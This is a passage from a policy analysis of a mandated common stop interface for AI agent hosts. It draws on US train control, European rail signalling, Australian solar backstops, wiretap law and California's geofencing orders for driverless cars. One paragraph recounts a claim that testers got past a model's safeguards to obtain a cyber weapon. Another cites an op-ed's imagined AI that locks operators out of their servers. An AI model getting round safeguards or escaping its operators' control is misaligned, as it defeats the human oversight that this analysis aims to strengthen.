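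### Who would pay, and who gains from a weak interface

The government has little reason to subsidise agent hosts. HITECH subsidies addressed slow adoption of health records software, while companies are already buying agents. Public money might still help small vendors meet a new requirement, much as Congress reimbursed telephone carriers for some wiretapping upgrades. Otherwise the cost would fall on customers. If a vendor spends $500,000 a year on compliance, that comes to $50 per customer with 10,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer with only 50.

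Purchasing rules would create demand more cheaply. Health-records certification is still voluntary, but some federal and state programmes encourage or require it. Governments could similarly buy agents only from conforming hosts, and bank regulators could ask banks to do the same. This would give vendors a reason to conform before any general mandate, although it would do little for a small business whose vendor did not sell to governments or banks.

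Established platforms would benefit most from a weak interface. They could accept the standard stop command but show useful details, such as which subagents are still running, only in their own paid console. MuleSoft already sells its kill switch as a product, and vendors like it would have less to sell if every host had to offer the same controls. Some customers might also prefer weak logs, because good ones could show that their own staff approved a bad payment. Hospitals that kept patient records to themselves had a similar interest.

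A mandate would therefore need to cover fees, delays and missing information as well as outright refusal. The Cures Act's "materially discourage" wording is a useful model, provided regulators enforce the mandate sooner than they enforced the Act.

### Whether large vendors would write the rules

Health-records vendors have had some success in shaping their certification rules. On 26 October 2026 ONC announced a final rule that cuts 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revises seven more. The rule is supposed to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The cuts are much smaller than ONC proposed in December 2025 (Landi 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

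The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, welcomed the result. It said that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, dropped some proposals it had questioned and postponed changes to the information-blocking rules that had concerned it. The statement shows that vendors got much of what they wanted, but it doesn't show that their lobbying was the reason, since ONC says others made suggestions too.

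Large agent vendors could keep a standard so weak that their existing products already pass, or they could fill it with features that smaller rivals can't afford, such as a control room staffed all night. The health-records case supports the first worry more than the second. But ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that removing criteria will lower barriers to entry and increase competition. If so, the old criteria kept some competitors out, whether or not anyone intended that.

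The same rule keeps FHIR at the centre of the programme but removes many requirements for particular functions. This is a sensible pattern for agent hosts, because a small vendor would find it easier to support a short list of common commands than a long list of features.

Microsoft's role in writing one of the draft standards creates a similar conflict of interest. The licence lets competitors use the code for free, which helps, but Microsoft could still add requirements that suit its own products. Regulators could make a requirement binding only after at least two unrelated vendors, one of them small, have implemented it independently and passed the same tests. They could also publish the changes each vendor requests.

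## How long adoption takes: train control and rooftop solar

Waiting for two independent vendors to implement a standard would delay a mandate on agent hosts, but other industries have lost more time afterwards, during installation. American railroads took twelve years to finish installing a safety system that Congress required in 2008. Europe's equivalent dates from the 1990s and covers about a tenth of the EU's main network. Australian states have moved faster with remote controls for rooftop solar panels, partly because they did not require them on existing panels.

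### Four stages of uptake

"Adoption" can mean four separate things, and a mandate needs all of them:

1. **A rule adopted.** The law requires hosts to accept a common stop command by a certain date.
2. **Equipment installed.** The accounts-payable agent's host has working code for the command.
3. **Equipment working together.** A monitoring program from one vendor can stop agents on another vendor's host.
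4. **Correct use in the field.** The finance controller has connected the monitoring program, knows when to order a stop and hasn't switched off the alarms.

An industry can be far along in one stage and have barely started the next, as with the falsified truck logs and the unshared hospital records.

### The train control law

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. Trackside equipment and radio messages give the locomotive limits on how fast and how far it may go. If the train is about to exceed either limit, an onboard computer applies the brakes.

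Safety investigators wanted automatic train control for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended studying it in 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told Congress that the costs still outweighed the direct safety benefits.

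On 12 September 2008, a commuter train collided head-on with a freight train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the commuter train's driver missed a red signal while texting. Thirty-four days after the crash, the president signed a law requiring train control. Congress had been considering a similar bill since 2007, so the crash sped up an existing process.

The law gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install train control systems on main lines that carried regular passenger trains or large amounts of freight including certain toxic materials. The systems had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains passing through switches left in the wrong position. They also had to work with one another, but neither Congress nor the FRA specified a common technology, so railroads had to connect their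 systems before they had agreed on how.

Installation cost about $14 billion, or roughly $243,000 for each mile the law covered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2018) put the freight railroads' share at $10.6 billion and the passenger railroads' at $3.5 billion. In 2009 the FRA had predicted safety benefits of $90 million a year and maintenance costs of $850 million a year, so maintenance alone would cost over nine times the value of the safety benefits. The FRA's estimate left out possible business benefits, such as fitting more trains onto a line, but most railroads chose simpler systems that offered few of them.

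The safety benefits were small because the accidents that led to the law are rare. Of 7,695 people who died on American railways over a decade, 75 were passengers. Most of the others were trespassers or people hit at road crossings, and train control does little to protect either group. A dramatic agent failure could likewise lead to a law that does little to prevent the largest losses. Before setting requirements, legislators should find out whether companies lose more money to runaway agents or to ordinary mistakes, such as duplicate payments, that nobody notices in time to stop.

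### A missed deadline

Railroads had to combine more than 20 major components, many of which engineers had yet to develop. They also needed radio frequencies, which were scarce in cities. In February 2013 an FRA official could name only four railroads that might meet the 2015 deadline.

METRO Magazine reported that by 2015 the railroads were warning Congress they would probably have to shut down major routes unless it extended the deadline. That May, a derailment in Philadelphia that train control would have prevented killed eight passengers. The crash stalled the extension until October, when Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads could get up to two more years if they had installed all their hardware, acquired their radio frequencies and gotten FRA approval for a revised schedule.

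During the extension, in December 2017, a passenger train derailed near DuPont, Washington, on a line where train control was not yet operating, and three passengers died. The NTSB counted 22 accidents it had investigated between 2008 and 2018 that train control could have prevented.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control was running on all 57,536 required miles. About $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans had helped the 41 railroads covered by the law.

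### Making one railroad's trains obey another's system

American trains often run on track that another railroad owns. A visiting locomotive has to process the owner's speed limits and stop orders as soon as it crosses the boundary, without halting to switch systems. This is the same problem as getting one company's monitoring program to stop an agent on another company's host.

Most railroads chose one of three positive train control systems. Two located trains using equipment in the track, and the third used satellite positioning, according to *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2019), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). At the end of March 2019, only 38 of the 227 pairs of track owners and visiting railroads that needed compatible systems had them, or 17%. Judged by mileage alone, the work would have looked nearly done, since METRO Magazine reported that the system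 was operating on almost 48,050 of nearly 58,000 required miles, or 83%, on the same date.

Railroads around Washington, New York and Boston mostly used one type of system, but it had no common specification. They had bought software from several vendors and built it around older equipment, and some had added their own functions. Two railroads with the same vendor could have different versions. About 20 boundaries on the main line still needed work in June 2019.

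Most railroads in the Chicago area also shared a system, but their locomotives ran out of memory because each had to store track data for every railroad it might visit. Until the vendor delivered a partial fix, seven months late, the largest freight railroads' trains could not work on one another's lines. Agent software could hit a similar limit. For example, a monitoring program that easily handles one host's logs might fall behind when it has to read logs from twenty.

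Testing also took a lot of coordination because both railroads in a pair had to be ready at the same time and find a free stretch of track. GAO found that only seven of the 31 railroads that needed compatible systems had finished by the end of 2019. Most of this work was therefore left for the final year.

A common interface reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose there are 30 agent hosts and 20 monitoring programs. Testing every pair takes 30 × 20 = 600 tests, while testing each product once against a shared standard takes 30 + 20 = 50. The railroads' experience suggests that 50 would be too few, because products that follow the same standard can still fail to work together. It would be sensible to also test the most widely used pairs.

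### After the system was running

Train control still fails sometimes after it has been fully installed. In 2023 it failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or roughly three trains a day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). Eight wider outages each affected several trains. These are small numbers for a national network, but the rule generally bars a train from running if its system fails to start, which can strand passengers.

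The FRA therefore proposed a compromise for outages that affect several trains. The trains could run under moderate speed limits for 24 hours, then only at very low speed until the railroad fixed the fault. Rail unions worried that this flexibility would delay repairs. Agent hosts could do something similar when a payment checker breaks. The host might allow small payments to established suppliers for the first day, then refuse all payments. Suppliers would be less likely to go unpaid, and the company would still have a reason to repair the checker quickly.

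Regulators also kept collecting data after installation. Railroads report every quarter how often positive train control failed, which part was responsible, and how often the system probably prevented an accident. The Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains that the FRA uses these figures to choose which railroads and stretches of track to inspect.

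Correct use has been harder to achieve. When a driver may have to stop for something on the track ahead, the train must be able to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and must never exceed 20 mph. In Restricted Mode, train control typically enforces only the upper limit, and it can't detect a standing train. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions since February 2024 and warns that some crews are treating the enforced limit as a safe speed. Five of the seven trains were travelling at 20 mph or less, so enforcing the limit would not have prevented those collisions.

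The investigations are preliminary, and the FRA also blames distraction and poor visibility. But the same risk applies to agents. A finance controller who knows that the host blocks payments above $1,000 may stop reading invoices for $900.

People also switch off safety equipment that gets in the way. After a speeding train killed 79 passengers in Spain in 2013, investigators found that someone had turned off the train control system because it wasn't working properly. In Germany, staff turned off a commuter train's system so that the train could make up lost time, and this probably contributed to a collision in 2016.

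### Europe's common system

The European Union specified a common technology, which the American law did not do. This technology, the European Train Control System, is meant to let trains cross borders without carrying separate equipment for each country. More than 20 national systems were still in use alongside it when the Austrian Court of Audit examined the Austrian railways in 2025.

By the end of 2024, railways had installed the system on about 12,400 km of line, or 10% of the EU's main transport network, and on 19% of the EU's trains and locomotives, according to the *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026) from ERA, the EU's rail agency. EU law requires the system on the core network, which is made up of the most important routes, by 2030. About 17% of the core network had it in 2024, and on current plans the EU will reach only about half its target by the deadline, according to Railway PRO's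 *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow*.

Railways that adopted the common standard still had problems with incompatible versions of it. The Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) found that Austria's national rail group had to refit some trains that already had the European system, because they no longer matched the trackside equipment. Differences between versions also obstructed traffic across borders. Five finished installations stood unused without ministry approval because it was unclear which approvals the law required.

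While old and new systems run side by side, railways pay for both and miss some of the expected gains. In February 2025, Czech railways began running trains solely on the European system on 622 km of track. The country's Supreme Audit Office found that safety and reliability had improved but none of the other planned benefits, such as shorter journeys and higher capacity, had appeared.

### Australia's switch for rooftop solar

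About a third of Australia's detached homes have solar panels, according to *VIC Emergency Backstop* (Chew, 2025), a presentation by an engineer at the electricity distributor AusNet. An inverter converts each home's solar power into the form that appliances and the grid use, and any surplus goes to the grid.

On a mild, sunny weekend, rooftop panels can meet so much of the demand that little is left for large power stations. The grid still needs some of those stations running to keep its voltage and frequency stable, and they can't run below a certain output. If demand for their power falls too low, the grid operator risks widespread blackouts. It can turn down large solar and wind farms first, but it had no way to turn down panels on private roofs.

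The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main power systems, therefore asked for an emergency backstop, a last-resort means of remotely reducing or switching off rooftop solar. AEMO's *Minimum system load* describes three levels of warning, the first usually issued about a day ahead so that electricity companies can respond. If their response isn't enough, local networks first reduce the power that homes send to the grid and may then turn the panels off. Homes still receive electricity from the grid, and an all-clear signal restores normal operation.

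Networks need one set of commands that works on every brand of inverter. Victoria, New South Wales and some other states use the Common Smart Inverter Profile – Australia (CSIP-AUS). The inverter connects over the internet to the local network's server, which sends it limits on its output. Victoria chose CSIP-AUS partly for national consistency, and Solar Victoria's *Emergency backstop training* refers installers to a single national list of compliant products. Requiring inverters to support CSIP-AUS is much like the interface mandate proposed for agent hosts.

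Victoria's rollout was delayed even with a shared protocol. The state planned to apply the requirement to new and upgraded home systems from 1 July 2024, then moved the date to 1 October, according to SolarQuotes' *The Cost Of Victoria’s Emergency Backstop For Solar* (2024). The trade site's *Problems With Victoria’s Emergency Backstop For Solar Drag On* reported significant unresolved problems four and a half months after the start.

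New South Wales was also late, although it could learn from other states' experience. In March 2026, the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026) told installers to expect the new duties from mid-year. Two months later, *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism CER Installer Portal Project Update 2* (2026) delayed the start to late 2026, beginning with priority areas and extending to the whole state by early 2027. The state was also reconsidering its 30 June deadline for compliant equipment.

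The cost was small by railway standards. RenewEconomy's *Solar industry irate as Victorians to bear cost of technology* reports that three Victorian distributors could pass on A$26.3 million to households, or A$6 to A$10 each per year. Solar owners would also lose an estimated A$4 to A$7 a year in exports. Critics thought it unfair to charge households for equipment that could switch off their own panels.

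### Whether the solar controls work

A compliant inverter will respond only if the installer chooses the right settings and registers it, and the home's internet connection keeps working. AEMO found that fewer than half of the solar systems installed in early 2022 had the correct settings under a related standard, which governs how inverters behave during grid disturbances. Many installers had picked the wrong option from a menu. That figure doesn't measure compliance with CSIP-AUS, which Victoria adopted later, but it shows how far practice can lag behind a rule. AEMO also warned that if compliance with the backstop rules didn't improve, South Australia, Victoria and Queensland might not have enough solar under remote control by 2025, according to PV Tech's *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM to manage rooftop solar*.

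In Victoria, a new solar inverter that goes offline, perhaps because the owner changed the Wi-Fi password, automatically stops exporting power until someone reconnects it, according to Powercor's *Emergency backstop for minimum system load events*. The home can still use its own solar power, but the owner loses a little money and so has a reason to fix the connection without a visit from an inspector. New South Wales is instead building a check into installation, with a portal that helps confirm that the network can communicate with each new system.

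By 2024, networks had used the controls only on very rare occasions, all in South Australia, according to AEMO's *Operating electricity grids with rooftop solar installations*. The state's requirement began in September 2020, and the first use came less than six months later, on 14 March 2021. AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* records that AEMO instructed the state that day to keep demand on the grid above the minimum needed for security. The local network then turned down rooftop solar, and did so again in November 2022 after a storm damaged the state's main transmission link with Victoria.

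These uses show that remote control can work in an emergency. But a control that operators use once every year or two needs regular tests, as an agent host's stop command would.

### What sped adoption up or slowed it down

| | US train control | European train control | Australian solar backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A fatal crash | Trains that can cross borders | Forecasts of an unstable grid |
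| Existing equipment | Railroads had to refit it | Railways had to refit it, sometimes twice | Mostly exempt |
| Common standard before the deadline | No | Yes, but it kept changing | Yes, in Victoria |
| Consequence of missing the deadline | Small fines, or no trains | A breach of EU law | A new system can't export power |
| Result | Complete after 12 years | 10% of the main network by the end of 2024 | In force in four states by 2025, after some delays |

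The Chatsworth crash led Congress to pass the law within weeks, but it didn't make the technology any readier. It may even have encouraged Congress to set a deadline before anyone knew what was feasible. Australia acted on forecasts, before solar power had caused a statewide blackout, and could phase in its rules.

Exempting old equipment did the most to speed adoption in Australia. A manufacturer can add a feature to next year's inverter far more cheaply than a railroad can take thousands of locomotives out of service. But the exemption leaves older systems uncovered until their inverters are replaced. If inverters last about 12 years, a rule for new and replacement systems would take roughly that long to reach every home with solar.

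Dozens of American railroads depended on a few suppliers, so one late software release could delay many of them. But in the Northeast, several suppliers produced versions that were incompatible with each other.

An agreed standard helped only when it stayed stable and came with a way to test products. The AI Kill Switch Act would repeat the American railroads' problem on a smaller scale, because its binding rule would be due before the government's shutdown standards.

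The penalties for railroads were either too small or too large. The FRA imposed nearly $400,000 in fines between 2017 and mid-2019, a trivial sum for a $14 billion project. The alternative was to halt trains across the country, which Congress was never likely to allow. The final extension worked better because a railroad had to finish its hardware to qualify. Victoria's export limit is better still because it is automatic, affects only the system at fault and ends as soon as the owner fixes the problem.

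### How agent hosts differ

Agent hosts are much easier to refit than trains because vendors can do it with a software update. A hosted platform could add a stop command for all its customers in a day once the code was ready. Software that users run themselves would take longer, because each user decides when to update. Exempting existing products, as Australia did, would make little sense for hosted platforms, but a short exemption might be reasonable for old versions of self-run software.

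Frequent updates also make conformity harder to maintain. Railways struggled with versions that changed over years, while Claude Code's list of hook events grew within months. The FRA took an average of 331 days to review a railroad's safety plan, and some plans ran to 5,000 pages. A host with monthly releases would put out about eleven versions in that time. A regulator could not approve each one in advance, so most releases would have to rely on the vendor's own tests. The standard should change much less often, perhaps once a year, and hosts should have to support the previous version for a fixed period.

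Anyone can also write a new host. The FRA could track the progress of each of the 41 railroads on its list, but nobody has a complete list of agent hosts, so a regulator couldn't calculate what share of them conformed. It could instead measure the share of activity that runs on conforming hosts. Banks, for example, might report how many automated payments came from hosts with valid certificates. That would miss agents that make no payments, but it would show whether the hosts handling money were complying.

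A realistic timetable would start when the standard and its tests are finished, regardless of when the law is passed. Large hosted platforms might then need about six months to add blocking, basic logs and a stop command that accurately reports whether it worked. Getting those controls to work with other companies' monitoring programs could take another year or more. These periods are guesses, but the railroads' experience supports the order well, and each stage should have its own deadline. Learning to use the controls correctly would continue indefinitely, because companies keep hiring staff and changing what their agents do.

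The solar rule also suggests a penalty that doesn't depend on inspectors. If a host loses contact with the program that supervises it, or fails a routine test of its stop command, its agents could lose the power to make payments or send messages but still be able to read and draft. The accounts-payable agent could keep matching invoices to purchase orders, but it couldn't pay them until someone restored the connection.

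## Who may order a stop, and how the power could be misused

A command that can halt a runaway agent can also halt one that is working properly. If every host accepts the same command, an intruder with a stolen password or an official with a grudge could use it. A mandate therefore has to specify who may issue it.

### Four possible holders

Four parties could have the power to stop the accounts-payable agent. The user is the clerk who gives the agent invoices. The deploying business is the clerk's employer, acting through its finance controller or a monitoring program. The host company runs the platform. The state might act through a regulator, the police or a minister.

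| Holder | Good reason to order a stop | How the power could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent is about to pay the wrong supplier | A clerk restarts an agent that the controller halted |
| Deploying business | Odd payments are appearing across departments | Managers ignore the alarm because a halt is costly |
| Host company | A fault in its software affects many customers | The vendor halts a customer's agents to win a billing dispute |
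| State | Agents are causing serious harm and nobody else will act | Officials single out a company they dislike |

The business has the strongest claim to stop the agent, because it set the task and bears any loss. Its clerk also needs to be able to stop it, since the clerk may notice a mistake first. A sensible rule is that anyone entitled to supervise an agent may stop it, but only someone with at least as much authority as the person who stopped it may restart it.

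The host company needs some power to stop agents itself, for example when a faulty update makes them repeat payments. Its contract should say when it may halt a customer's agents and how quickly it must tell the customer.

### Requiring the interface without giving the state access

A host checks the credentials that come with a stop command before obeying it. The law can standardize the command's format and effect while letting each customer decide whose credentials count. Almost every new American car already has the same diagnostic connector, for example, but regulators can't use it to switch off someone's engine.

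Under such a law, an official who wanted to stop the accounts-payable agent would need a legal order against the company or its host. Someone there would read the order before carrying it out and could object. The AI Kill Switch Act takes the same approach to models.

A common interface would still make direct state control easier to add later. At present, a government that wanted such control would have to deal with each vendor's system. Once every host accepted the same command, legislators could require hosts to accept a government credential as well. A mandate could guard against this by forbidding hosts to accept government credentials, although a later legislature could repeal the ban.

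### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. They note that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and that half think development should pause. This public fear explains why legislators want to act quickly, but it doesn't resolve any of these questions.

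All three arose in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models for everyone.

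The government did not publish its legal basis, and the two sides disagreed about the grounds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past one model's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process.

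The episode also shows why a control needs to be selective. An order about foreign users became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to carry out a smaller one. Similarly, if a host can only halt all its customers' agents at once, an order about one company's payments will stop every customer's payments.

Supporters of emergency powers worry more that the power won't exist when it is needed. An opinion piece published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu urges the president and Congress to act together, and cites the AI Kill Switch Act as one way to do so. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He wanted outside assessments of the risk and protection against political favouritism, according to Rozenshtein.

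Others doubt that the idea is sound. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describe an imaginary AI that disables air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers, and argue that such science fiction makes for bad policy. Colgan and colleagues object instead that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

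Klaassen and Frazier's questions are much easier to answer for a host than for a national emergency power. With a host, the customer decides, the command names one agent or run, and a company needs no special justification for stopping its own software. The questions become difficult when the state gives the order. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. A reasonable response is to let officials act on incomplete evidence only through orders that are short-lived and easy to reverse.

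### The wiretap law

The United States has already required an industry to build controls for official use. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on 25 October 1994. Digital and wireless technology was making telephone wiretaps harder. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains that Congress wanted police to keep the surveillance abilities they already had. Investigators still needed a court order or other legal authority.

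Telephone companies, which the law calls carriers, had to be able to:

1. isolate and intercept one customer's communications
2. identify the calls that customer made and received
3. deliver both to investigators somewhere other than the carrier's premises
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the investigation.

The law required legal authorisation for any interception at the carrier's premises, and one of the carrier's employees, rather than the police, had to activate it.

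CALEA was a capability mandate that led to a common interface. It barred law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of equipment. Under its safe harbour, a carrier that followed a published industry standard counted as compliant, as the Federal Register (1997) explains. Carriers therefore had a strong reason to adopt the same standard even though the law didn't name one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) says it generally let industry write the standards and became formally involved only if someone petitioned it.

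The first standard, J-STD-025, satisfied neither side. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to delay CALEA indefinitely while a narrower standard was developed. The FBI and the Justice Department complained in March 1998 that the standard would not provide some of the information the law entitled them to and would deliver some of it too late. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes both challenges.

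The FCC (1999) required the whole standard and added six of the nine extra capabilities the FBI wanted. An appeals court struck down four of the six in 2000, and the FCC restored them in 2002. A mandate on agent hosts could expand in the same way if the police gained a role in it, with each new version adding something investigators wanted.

Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally paid for newer equipment themselves. But according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, neither the FBI nor the FCC knew what share of carriers complied, because nobody had a complete list of carriers. A regulator of agent hosts would have the same difficulty.

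By 2006 the FCC had also extended the 1994 law to broadband companies and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It did so by interpreting the existing law, without a new vote in Congress. These firms could follow a safe-harbour standard or hire a trusted third party to handle the technical work, according to the Federal Register (2006). The extension is the best evidence for the worry that an interface with a limited purpose will later serve broader ones.

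### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. The phones were on Vodafone's network, and its Ericsson switches (the computers that connect calls) came with wiretap functions. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program that would have let its staff order taps and keep a record of them. The intruders installed hidden software that turned on the functions directly and copied calls to prepaid phones.

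Engineers found the software after an update to it interfered with text messages. Vodafone removed it before investigators could trace the listeners, and a Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million.

Vodafone had a powerful control that it didn't monitor because it didn't use it. An agent host could create the same danger if it shipped with a remote log reader or stop command that the customer never set up. Such a control should stay off until the customer assigns someone to it, and any attempt to use it should raise an alert.

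In the second case, US officials found in 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, which could have shown China whom the United States was watching. China denied involvement.

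The two cases support somewhat different conclusions. In Greece, the built-in wiretap functions gave the intruders much of what they needed. Salt Typhoon's hackers exploited weaknesses in ordinary network equipment and could have stolen call records even without CALEA, but the wiretap systems put especially sensitive information in a predictable place.

Carriers already had to file security plans for these systems with the FCC, but the hackers still got in. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew that ruling in November 2025, after its leadership had changed. Security rules for a stop interface would need to require outside testing as well as filed plans.

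### How far a stop command resembles a wiretap

Misuse of a stop is usually easier to detect and reverse than misuse of a wiretap. A good wiretap is invisible to its target, so an intruder can use one to read data for months. The victim of a false stop will usually notice that the service has halted, and will notice sooner if the host automatically tells the customer. The company can then restart the agent, although it can't always recover a missed deadline, whereas stolen secrets can't be made secret again.

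An unauthorized stop does damage immediately. Someone with access to a host's master control could halt the agents of thousands of companies and demand a ransom. A thief could halt only a company's fraud-detection agent, then steal from the company while the agent is off. Intruders can already attack vendors' own controls, but a common interface would let them reuse one method on many hosts.

The action log is the part of the proposed mandate most like a wiretap, because anyone who can read it live can follow a company's business. "Approve" is probably the most dangerous command, because an intruder could use it to release a fraudulent payment that the host had held. The interface should therefore require separate credentials for stopping an agent, reading its log, and approving actions or resuming work. Someone who stole a stop credential could still disrupt the company or halt its fraud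 checks, but couldn't approve a payment with it.

### Ordering driverless cars out of an area

California has a much narrower precedent for official orders to autonomous machines. Since 1 July 2026, police officers, emergency dispatchers and other first responders have been able to send the operator of a driverless fleet an "emergency geofencing message". Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The text of the law, as published by FindLaw, limits the power in several ways:

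- There must be an emergency, meaning a sudden and unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.
- The message must identify a location.
- The official must state how long the restriction will initially last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it if necessary.

The company directs the cars, so the official never gains control of them. The law doesn't require a common technical interface. Officials can use any commonly available means of communication and give an address, an intersection or coordinates. Each company must tell officials how to reach it, so a city with three fleets might need three procedures.

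The law included this time limit, but a draft of the regulations under it by the state's motor vehicle department did not (California DMV, 2025). The draft would have banned the cars until the agency that sent the message let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond the law, and the department agreed, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the final regulations, as under the law, an order ends when its stated time runs out unless an official extends it. This prevents a forgotten order from closing a street indefinitely, but firefighters at a long fire have to remember to extend theirs. A company that ignores an order could have its permit restricted or suspended, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports.

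San Francisco was already sending similar messages before the law took effect, with poor results during a power outage on 20 December 2025. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes one building fire:

- At 5:32 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to the fire and told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message at 5:37.
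- A Waymo car then blocked another fire unit on its way there.
- At 5:43 dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line about a car that was fully blocking a street.
- At 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo that day, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The city was arguing for tighter rules and admits that its records weren't designed to measure the cars' effects. Even so, the timeline is good evidence that a message does little if nobody at the company is ready to act on it. The new law requires companies to answer their emergency lines within 30 seconds.

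It is hard to tell how well the new power works, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish how many geofencing messages are sent or how quickly fleets respond. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July, three days after the law took effect. The mayor wrote that the manual overrides for emergency workers reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). That complaint concerned controls on the cars, not geofencing messages.

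A narrow emergency power hasn't replaced broader restrictions, which officials still use. In October, San Francisco kept Waymo out of parts of the waterfront during Fleet Week (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026). In November, the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

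A similar order could work for software agents. If agents were flooding a hospital's appointment system, an official could tell hosts to keep their agents away from that system for two hours. The agents could continue their other work, and the official wouldn't need access to any company's controls or logs.

### Safeguards and their price

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
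| Signed orders that name the sender, the agent and the time | Forged orders, and old ones that someone sends again | A lost key can block a genuine order |
| Approval by two people | One dishonest or deceived person | Delay, especially at night |
| Narrow scope | Harm to unrelated work | Time to work out which agent is at fault |
| Automatic expiry | Orders that officials forget | An order may lapse before the danger passes |
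| Public reports of official orders | Favouritism and routine overuse | Administrative work, and a risk of exposing investigations |

The effect of requiring two people is easy to estimate. Suppose five people at a host company can order a halt of all its customers' agents, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each person's key. If one key is enough, the thief's chance of success is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

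If the host requires two keys, the chance falls to about 0.1%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, but one convincing fake email might fool several people.

If each keyholder can respond within five minutes 90% of the time, at least two of the five will be available 99.95% of the time. In a small firm with only two keyholders, both will be available just 81% of the time, so almost one urgent halt in five would be late. A better rule for ordinary use would let one person halt an agent immediately and require a second person to restart it. The host could reserve two-person approval for halts that affect many customers.

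When an official's stop order expires, control should return to the customer, who would decide whether to restart the agent. An agent that restarts automatically may repeat the harm.

Action logs need their own limits. The accounts-payable agent's log contains suppliers' bank details and shows which employee approved each payment. A hospital agent's log might contain patients' diagnoses. American investigators can already demand records from online services with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the type of record. A mandate would make those records more complete and easier to search, so it could increase surveillance without giving the police any new power.

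Sensible limits on the log would include a fixed date for deleting old entries and a record of everyone who reads it. The host could also tell the customer about each government request unless a court orders it to wait. Employers can misuse logs as well. If a company ranks its staff by how quickly they approve payments, the staff will probably read each payment less carefully. With these limits, an investigator may need an entry that the host has deleted, or may spend hours getting permission to read one.

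Hospitals and other essential services need a way to keep working after a stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, made a similar point about driverless cars when he told ABC7 San Francisco that an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. Eran Kahana of Stanford told Hall that shutdown controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, also advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

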